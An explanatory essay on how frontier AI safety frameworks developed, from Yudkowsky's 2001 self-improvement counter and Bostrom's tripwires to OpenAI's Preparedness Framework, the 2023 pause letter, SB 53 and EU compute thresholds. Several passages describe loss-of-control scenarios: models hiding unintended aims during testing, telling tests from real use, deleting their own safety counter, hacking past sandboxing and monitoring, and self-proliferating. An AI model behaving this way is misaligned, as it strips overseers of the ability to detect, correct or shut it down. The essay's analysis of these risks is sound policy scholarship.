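# Safety frameworks for frontier AI development: from extinction warnings to company policies, public pledges and law

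## What a safety framework is, and how extinction differs from catastrophe

A safety framework is a written policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. AI companies began publishing such policies in September 2023. Governments then got companies to pledge to write them, and the European Union and California have since required them by law. The idea goes back to the early 2000s, when a small number of researchers began arguing that advanced AI could end humanity. They proposed rules for its development before any company had a model worth testing for such risks.

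Much of the argument about these rules is over how bad an outcome they are meant to prevent. An extinction-level risk is the risk that all or nearly all people die, or that humans permanently lose control of the future. A catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm short of that, though documents differ on how many deaths or how much damage counts.

Most frameworks work mainly through if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the company will have safeguards Y in place or will not proceed. X is a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability. The company checks whether a model has reached it by running a dangerous-capability evaluation, such as a test of whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" when it can give a novice meaningful help in making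 a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have protections against theft and misuse in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" when it can help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, or can run the whole process of making one without a human. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve published frameworks. All twelve include some safeguards for release and some form of accountability, but only nine have capability thresholds, and eight have conditions for halting development.

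### Frontier models and training compute

The rules apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Capability is hard to measure, and nobody can measure it before the model exists, so legislators have used training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

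The usual estimate needs two numbers. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training procedure works backwards to correct the error. Hence the approximation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

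training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025. Its developers' technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives one trillion parameters in total, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The number to use is 32 billion. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many sub-networks and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The others do no arithmetic for that token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B: all 47 billion of its parameters must sit in memory, but the cost of computation follows the 13 billion that are active. So for Kimi K2:

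6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 30 percent of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. It is 3 percent of the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. Using the full trillion parameters instead would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the European threshold and just below the Californian one.

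The estimate also leaves out all compute used after the initial training run. Later stages such as fine-tuning count towards both thresholds, and the Commission also counts the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data. Kimi K2's developers did a good deal of such work, but it would have had to more than triple the total to put the model over the European threshold. A larger model would need less extra compute to cross it. *Kimi K3*, which describes a successor, lists 104 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size on as much text as Kimi K2 had would take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

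Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train AI models, puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, between the two thresholds, and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, above both. Around the middle of 2025, the group knew of 33 models over 10^25 but had numerical estimates above 10^26 for only two of them. It also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it would grow tenfold, enough to go from the European threshold to the Californian one, in under a year and a half.

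The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability, and it can designate a model as a systemic risk even below the threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. One such technique, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, adds nothing to its training compute. The Commission's guidelines also don't require a developer who trains a small model to imitate a larger one to count the compute that went into the larger one. Outsiders also have trouble checking how much compute a developer used. Where developers publish too little, Epoch infers training compute from a model's test scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A compute threshold is a reasonable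 way to decide which developers to question, but a poor measure of how dangerous their models are.

### Two routes to disaster

People who fear that AI could cause mass death, or worse, describe two ways it might happen. The first is misuse, in which someone uses a model to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it.

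Misuse is easier to picture, because the model supplies a skill the attacker lacks. OpenAI's worst biological case is a new, highly lethal pathogen that spreads easily, which the company thinks could kill millions of people. The corresponding fear in cybersecurity is a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems unaided, allowing a lone attacker to reach military or industrial targets. There is evidence for the early steps. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. However, failing to rule out that a model could help is weaker evidence than showing that it does, and causing a pandemic would take a great deal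 of laboratory work even with good instructions.

Loss of control takes more steps, and more of them are conjecture. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document in which the company explains how it meets the new laws, describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The feared sequence often starts with AI research. Once models can do researchers' work, each generation helps to build the next, and progress accelerates. One of OpenAI's markers for the Critical level here is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The company warns that its oversight might miss new risks at that speed, including risks to human control of the system. If the system also has aims that its makers did not intend, hides them during testing, and can acquire computers and money against active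 resistance, there may be nobody able to stop it. There is already some evidence for one of these steps. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could allow a dangerous ability to go undetected in testing.

Each route calls for its own safeguards. To prevent misuse, a company can monitor its users, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and protect the weights (the model's learned parameters) from theft. If the model itself acts against the company, screening customers does little good, and the test results are also suspect. The routes can also combine. OpenAI notes that a model able to hack past its sandboxing and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

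The biological and loss-of-control cases also differ in how close they come to extinction. OpenAI puts the biological case at millions of deaths, which would leave more than 99 percent of humanity alive. It gives no number for loss of control, but a permanent loss of control over the future is by definition an extinction-level outcome, even if nobody dies.

### Four kinds of instrument

How much a promise is worth depends on the kind of document it appears in. Statements of principles, which researchers, nonprofits and governments have all written, are the least binding. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, for example, governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, which affirmed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. Nobody is responsible for checking whether signatories follow such a statement, and those who ignore it risk little more than criticism.

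A company's own policy is far more specific, but the company writes it, applies it and can rewrite it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. A company can also bring in an external evaluator to test its models or audit its safeguards. In its document on legal compliance, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek such input. If a company breaks its own policy, it faces only the consequences that its board, staff, customers and critics can impose, unless a law adds others.

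A pledge to a government is a public promise to somebody with power over the company, usually in wording that officials and companies have agreed on. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Anyone can compare that number with the twenty companies that signed, and this kind of public comparison is the main check on a pledge. A pledge is voluntary and creates no new legal duty, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking it. But a company that breaks one risks its standing with the government and gives legislators a reason to decide that promises are not enough.

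Legislatures write laws, public authorities enforce them, and companies that break them can face financial penalties. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the revenue threshold. The European Commission alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can impose fines from 2 August 2026.

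Company policies and law can overlap. In California, a company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but once it has published them, the state can penalize it for not following them. This makes these promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

### When extinction is the motive

Many people want rules for frontier AI without thinking about extinction. They may be worried about terrorism, fraud or corporate secrecy. A proposal therefore counts as motivated by extinction-level risk only if that motive appears in its text or its authors stated it at the time. This excludes motives that authors claim only in hindsight or that their opponents attribute to them.

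In a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI defines catastrophic risk as the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or of severe harm or death to many people. It adds that this includes "existential risk", the field's term for extinction and comparably permanent disasters. Such a mention shows that extinction was among the reasons for a proposal, but not that it was the chief reason. In the corresponding footnote of the April 2025 version, OpenAI refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries and no longer mentions existential risk.

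SB 53 is a mixed case. It never uses the word "extinction", but the legislature's findings list loss of control, hacking and biological attacks as sources of catastrophic risk. A bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025) names three advocacy groups as sponsors, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists among the supporters a large service workers' union and several groups concerned that AI could "go rogue" and harm people. Some of this coalition may well have had extinction in mind. But a rogue system that harms people is a much broader worry than extinction, and the supporters' motives are not necessarily those of the bill's authors. On this evidence the law fails the test, though particular provisions may still descend from proposals that pass it.

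### How much harm counts

The definitions of harm in these documents differ in scale by several orders of magnitude. The EU AI Act has two relevant definitions, both in *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes online. "Systemic risk" refers to a significant impact on the European market, through a model's reach or harm to such things as public health, safety or society as a whole. The European Commission counts loss of control over a model among these risks. A "serious incident" is an event that has already happened, and one death is enough for it to qualify. The last column of the table compares each definition's minimum number of victims with a world population of about 8.3 billion.

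| Definition | Smallest harm that counts | People alive per victim at that minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (2025), "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | About 4 million, if "thousands" means 2,000 |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | About 160 million |
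| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No figure | None can be calculated |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death of one person or serious harm to one person's health, among other harms | 8.3 billion |

The exact numbers have no scientific basis. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California State Assembly analysed in committee, set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the final law sets it at more than 50. OpenAI now uses two definitions of catastrophe. Its legal compliance document starts from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the company reserves the right to define catastrophe differently in its own policy. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under the compliance document but fall below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, although the company says its other safety measures also address smaller harms.

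All of these figures are minimums, so an event that killed everybody would exceed every one of them. Low minimums have a practical advantage, because a developer who must guard against 51 deaths has to start work well before a model could threaten millions. But SB 53 sets no higher threshold, so a developer's duties and the $1 million maximum penalty are the same for a risk to 51 people as for a risk to everyone alive. The law's definition also requires a single incident, so it fits poorly with a gradual loss of control in which no single event kills anybody.

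## Early guidelines written with extinction in mind, 2001 to 2022

### A brake for self-improving AI

In April 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 21-year-old researcher at the Singularity Institute, released a draft of a treatise on how to build an AI that would stay benevolent however intelligent it became. The institute, a small nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), planned to build such an AI itself. In the version he finished that June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) counted an unfriendly superhuman AI loose on the internet as a "total loss for humanity".

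He worried most about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI that can rewrite its own code uses each improvement to find the next and far surpasses human ability before anyone reacts. When this becomes possible depends on computing power and the AI's programming ability, not on how much safety work has been done, so a project could reach the danger point with that work half finished.

Yudkowsky's answer was a "controlled ascent", which in its simplest form uses a counter. The system records every improvement it makes to itself, such as a new rule of thumb or a better setting. Suppose it normally makes 1,000 a day. At the end of each day, the programmers review the system and press a key to approve the changes. If 10,000 unapproved improvements accumulate, the system warns the programmers. At 50,000, it stops improving itself and waits. If some automatic learning process continues anyway and the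 count reaches 51,000, the system saves its state and shuts down. It checks the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

Yudkowsky wanted this feature in every self-improving system, however primitive, but he called it a stopgap. The counter would miss a few very large improvements, and an AI able to read its own code might delete it as a bug. A more advanced AI would have to accept that its judgement might be faulty and make stopping for that reason one of its own goals.

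The counter works like an if-then commitment. It measures much the same thing as OpenAI's 2025 marker for accelerating AI research, though within one program rather than across a whole field. Yudkowsky expected the software to halt itself, whereas a company's framework depends on managers halting a product that earns money.

Yudkowsky asked less of companies than of his own institute. He wanted any company that thought its system might one day surpass humans to build in each safety feature one stage before the system would need it. The institute also issued a shorter list of design recommendations, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. One of them called for an AI to model the process that had created it, to help it recognise its makers' mistakes. McCullagh (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, reported Yudkowsky's hope that the guidelines would gain the same standing as the Foresight Institute's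 rules for nanotechnology, under which only companies that accepted the rules would get the hardware. Academics showed little interest, and one well-known researcher told McCullagh to call when there was running code.

Yudkowsky did not want governments to enforce any of this. He expected Congress to pass something unworkable, such as a requirement for unbreakable laws of robotics, and he doubted that any law could be both checkable in court and sufficient to make an AI friendly. He thought a ban would only give the lead to whoever ignored it. He even favoured secrecy, and said that a project that found itself in a hard takeoff should call the institute's adviser, who should tell nobody else.

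Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that this put far too much trust in researchers' good intentions. He predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to wealthy organisations, which would make the AIs pursue the organisations' own aims of profit, or political and military power. The guidelines did not define terms such as "valid" and "good", so these organisations could interpret them as they liked. Hibbard wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, and he drafted a regulation at the institute's request.

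Hibbard was right about who would own the machines. Yudkowsky's doubt about verification has also held up, since even SB 53 regulates companies' procedures rather than the safety of the resulting AI. His institute, MIRI, has since changed its position on bans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written there by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes an international halt to dangerous advances.

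### Bostrom and the logic of a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave academics a vocabulary for these fears. In a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, he put a badly programmed superintelligence in the same category as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued at length that an AI could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

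Bostrom's proposed precautions included "tripwires", tests that developers run on a system, perhaps without its knowledge, shutting it down if they find dangerous abilities or behaviour. These are closer to today's dangerous-capability evaluations than Yudkowsky's counter is. Bostrom also saw that an AI too weak to defeat its makers would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough, so good behaviour in tests might prove very little.

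With Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, Bostrom also worked out why developers might neglect safety even if they understood the danger. In their model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each team has a certain capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI:

score = capability − care

The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and takes complete care, for a score of −0.2. A weaker rival with a capability of 0.6 can win by reducing its care to 0.7, which raises its score to −0.1. The world then faces a 30 percent chance of disaster. More teams and greater enmity between them can both raise the danger. A team that would be just as happy to see its rival win has no reason to take less care. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about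 one another's capabilities.

### Puerto Rico and the Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with extinction-level risks, brought AI researchers together with people like Bostrom at a conference in Puerto Rico. Many leading researchers signed the resulting open letter, which called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter did not mention extinction, and probably far fewer of them would have signed if it had. Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research, so AI researchers could now get grants to work on safety.

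The institute held a follow-up meeting in January 2017 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. All three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge attended (CSER, 2017). Before the meeting, the organisers gathered ideas from existing reports on AI and polled the participants about them. Small groups then redrafted the candidate principles. The organisers kept only the 23 that won at least 90 percent agreement, a rule also described in the You On AI Field Guide's *Asilomar AI Principles*. Gizmodo Australia soon reported nearly 2,300 endorsements.

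Most of the principles deal with research funding or with values such as privacy. Four bear directly on how to develop dangerous AI:

- **Race avoidance.** Teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. This is the remedy for the race in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but there were no common standards in 2017 for anyone to cut.
- **Capability caution.** Since experts disagree, nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. This is a rule for planners, who will not prepare for an ability that they have assumed to be impossible.
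- **Risks.** Developers must plan for risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact, which means probability multiplied by harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive then deserves as much effort as the certain death of 8.3 million.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves must be under strict safety and control measures.

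The principle on risks explicitly mentions the risk of extinction, so the document counts as a proposal written with extinction in mind. It also ranks extinction above smaller disasters, which SB 53 does not. But the principle on self-improvement is much weaker than Yudkowsky's controlled ascent of 2001, which specified what to count and when to stop. The Asilomar participants asked only for "strict" measures. The voting rule probably explains some of this, since a principle would have failed if it included a number or specific duty that a tenth of the participants objected to.

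One idea did pass almost unchanged from the theorists to the signatories of the Asilomar principles. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that superintelligent AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The last Asilomar principle is nearly the same, but adds that such AI should not serve a single state or organisation.

### What the biologists did in 1975

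The organizers chose the venue for its history. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg had asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They sorted experiments by estimated hazard and matched each class to a level of containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed facilities. They also wanted riskier work to use host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet.

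In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into guidelines with four levels of physical containment and made compliance a condition of its grants. It later relaxed the guidelines as the feared accidents did not occur.

The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 used the same venue as the biologists but did not adopt their method. Their principles included no pause in research and no graded levels of containment, and no funder was ready to enforce them. The biologists had an easier job, because they could list the experiments that worried them and most of those experiments depended on public grants. The AI researchers were worried about systems that did not exist, and private companies were paying for much of the leading work. Graded containment reached AI only in 2023, when Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories.

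### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. The Charter does not mention extinction, but its most unusual provision makes little sense without some fear of it. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

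OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

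In terms of the race model, this is a promise to have no enmity towards a careful rival. It is a good idea in principle but would be very hard to apply, because OpenAI would have to estimate a competitor's chance of success from the outside, and small differences in that estimate would change the decision. A rival with a 25 percent chance of succeeding in any given year has a 44 percent chance over two years, so OpenAI would keep competing. At 30 percent a year, the two-year chance is 51 percent, and OpenAI would stand aside. Nobody can forecast a new technology that precisely. Better information about the rival would help, but in the model it makes a race more dangerous, at least until somebody withdraws.

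OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned, and the promise applies only when the rival is ahead. OpenAI therefore never has to act on the promise if it believes that it is leading or that nobody else is careful enough. The Charter does not require OpenAI to stop competing with a reckless rival, even though that is when a race is most dangerous.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the main American antitrust statute, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI down. Their complaint is based on the companies' public statements, and the allegation is unproven. A company may always leave a market on its own, but the Charter envisages "case-by-case agreements" with a competitor, and antitrust lawyers look for agreements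 to stop competing.

OpenAI did act on its statement in the Charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce how much research it published. It cited this passage in February 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared the model would be used to produce spam and fake news. It released the full model that November.

OpenAI has never announced that the condition for standing aside was met. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise among the arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. Altman (2026) leaves the promise out of *Our principles*, a new statement of the company's approach. He expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This keeps the idea of a halt but drops the condition that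 would trigger it and the offer to let someone else win. Altman also promises to be open about how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't explain this change.

Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so OpenAI may not have formally withdrawn the promise, but relying on it would be unwise. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose limits on superintelligence but praise commercial competition as a driver of progress and a protection against concentrated power.

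### The guidelines most governments preferred

A few groups were writing about superintelligence, but many more were writing about bias, privacy and accountability. For their 2019 survey, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents and coded the ethical principles in each. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The documents mostly addressed discrimination, surveillance, loss of trust and other harms from systems already in use.

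The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the 2017 principles as formative for many later efforts in AI ethics. If so, later authors drew on the principles about values but mostly ignored those about superintelligence.

The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 with the support of 42 governments. Under the principles, AI should be fair, transparent, accountable, secure and good for people and the planet. The safety principle is that systems should work properly throughout their life and that people should be able to override or retire them if they cause undue harm. This principle would apply to a dangerous frontier model as much as to a faulty credit-scoring program, but it includes no test for dangerous abilities and no point at which development must stop.

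The European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI published ethics guidelines in April 2019 that set seven requirements for "trustworthy" AI, including human oversight and technical robustness, with a list of questions for developers to ask themselves. The experts briefly acknowledged long-term concerns, but added in a footnote that many people considered superintelligence unrealistic. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, later complained that it had reduced the absolute prohibitions he had helped draft to "critical concerns". One of the prohibitions would have covered AI that people can no longer understand or control.

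## Calls for a pause, licences and an international agency, spring 2023

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 gave people who feared extinction a real product to point to. The model could pass a simulated bar exam, and ChatGPT had already made language models familiar to the public. Over the next eleven weeks, campaigners, researchers and OpenAI itself called for measures that the Asilomar participants had avoided, including a halt to training, government licences and an international inspectorate.

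### Six months without a larger model

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal law.

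To explain its reasons, the institute asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of civilisation. The last two are extinction-level risks, so the letter meets the test of motive, but someone who worried only about propaganda could sign it too. The signatories were a mixed group that included Elon Musk, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whose institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures.

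The proposed pause was narrower than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. But it had not defined "more powerful" than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. The institute later cited an estimate that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. By the usual formula, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would put GPT-4 at roughly 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling at that level would have been about twice the threshold Europe later chose and less than a quarter of California's.

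The institute explained what governments should do with the time in a second document, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published on 12 April. It made seven recommendations:

- Independent auditors should certify powerful general-purpose models before release.
- Governments should control access to large amounts of computing power.
- Each country should set up an AI agency.
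- Developers of general-purpose AI should be strictly liable for harm, which means that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
- Developers should watermark their models so that they can trace leaks. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked a month earlier.
- Governments should spend far more on technical safety research.
- Governments should set standards for labelling AI-generated content.

The plan for computing power was the most ambitious. A developer would have to complete a risk assessment before it could use enough specialised chips to train a leading model. Cloud companies would check who their customers were, governments would monitor data centres, and the chips would carry software that alerted regulators to an unauthorised training run. The institute chose to control computing power because it is much easier to track than talent, data or algorithms. Training a model like GPT-4 took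 thousands of chips running for months, and only a few companies could supply them.

The policy paper has less to do with extinction than the letter does. The institute mentioned the danger to "human existence" once, as the most harrowing of several possibilities, and most of its recommendations don't depend on extinction being possible. It also conceded that governments might not be able to carry out all the recommendations within six months. If they could not, a pause of fixed length would end with the protocols unfinished, and developers would resume training under the old rules.

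### Yudkowsky asks for a permanent halt

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article in TIME on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about 30 years, while the institute wanted a pause of six months.

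He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the compute that anyone could use to train a model. The cap would have to fall over time, because better algorithms get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, the cap would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years to keep the same models out of reach.

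Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement caused an uproar. He wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later he clarified that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should not back down if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate, and he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He proposed force to answer the objection he had raised against bans in 2001. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

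Yudkowsky's conclusion follows from his premise, since almost any measure is justified if it prevents otherwise certain death. Most of the people calling for rules did not accept that premise. Anyone who put the risk at 5 or 10 percent had to weigh it against the danger of a war between nuclear powers, which his enforcement plan would increase.

### A licence to train

On 16 May, Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a senator asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman's first was a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. His second was a set of safety standards, with tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. His third was for independent experts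 to audit whether models met the standards. Altman thought licences would be needed as AI approached artificial general intelligence, but not for current models.

Altman's motive was less clear than his proposal. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 remark about superhuman machine intelligence and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and Marcus, another witness, pointed out that he had still not named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction. However, the senator who asked for specific reforms had told the witnesses to assume that somebody might use AI "to kill all of us", and Altman referred to that assumption when he described his tests.

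Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and a third co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, cited "the possibility of existential risk" as a reason to act in advance. They thought AI systems might, within ten years, outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They suggested that governments could merge the leading projects into one, or that developers could agree to limit the yearly growth in frontier models' abilities. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would eventually come under an international authority "like an IAEA".

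The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The equivalent that OpenAI's founders proposed would inspect AI systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer could release a model. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this practical, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. But the IAEA cannot stop a determined government. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later, and an AI agency could fail in the same way. A stolen copy of a model's weights is also far easier to move than uranium.

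OpenAI's founders rejected a complete halt because, they said, it would take something like "a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. This fair objection also applies to much of their own plan. An authority that limits yearly growth in capability has to find every developer who exceeds the limit, which requires nearly as much monitoring as enforcing a ban.

### One sentence on extinction

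On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign.

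In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and they wanted to make this easier. Many leading researchers signed the statement, which dealt only with extinction, a subject the Puerto Rico letter had left out eight years earlier.

But the statement demands no specific action, so a chief executive could sign it and still start training a larger model. The heads of the three companies had not signed the pause letter, which would have required them to give something up. On the day the statement appeared, the Future of Life Institute (2023) responded that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

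### Tests that could trigger a rule

The licence Altman proposed depended on tests that barely existed. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, also published in May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) described what such tests should measure. The 21 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wanted both dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model would tend to cause extreme harm. They counted as extreme, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a threshold far below extinction.

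"Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed nine abilities to test for, including hacking, deception, help with weapons, building other AI systems, and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes, earns money and runs copies of itself on rented computers. The paper proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if it had the abilities needed to cause extreme harm, on the assumption that somebody would misuse it or that it would misbehave by itself. The developer would then need very strong evidence of safety before releasing it.

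Before training a new model, a developer would test smaller ones to predict what it could do, then test the new model at intervals during training. If the results were bad enough, the developer would delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a weaker model instead. It would then assess the risks, release the model on a small scale and expand access gradually, monitoring throughout. Unlike the six-month pause, a halt under this scheme would be a response to test results and would last until the developer had dealt with the problem they revealed.

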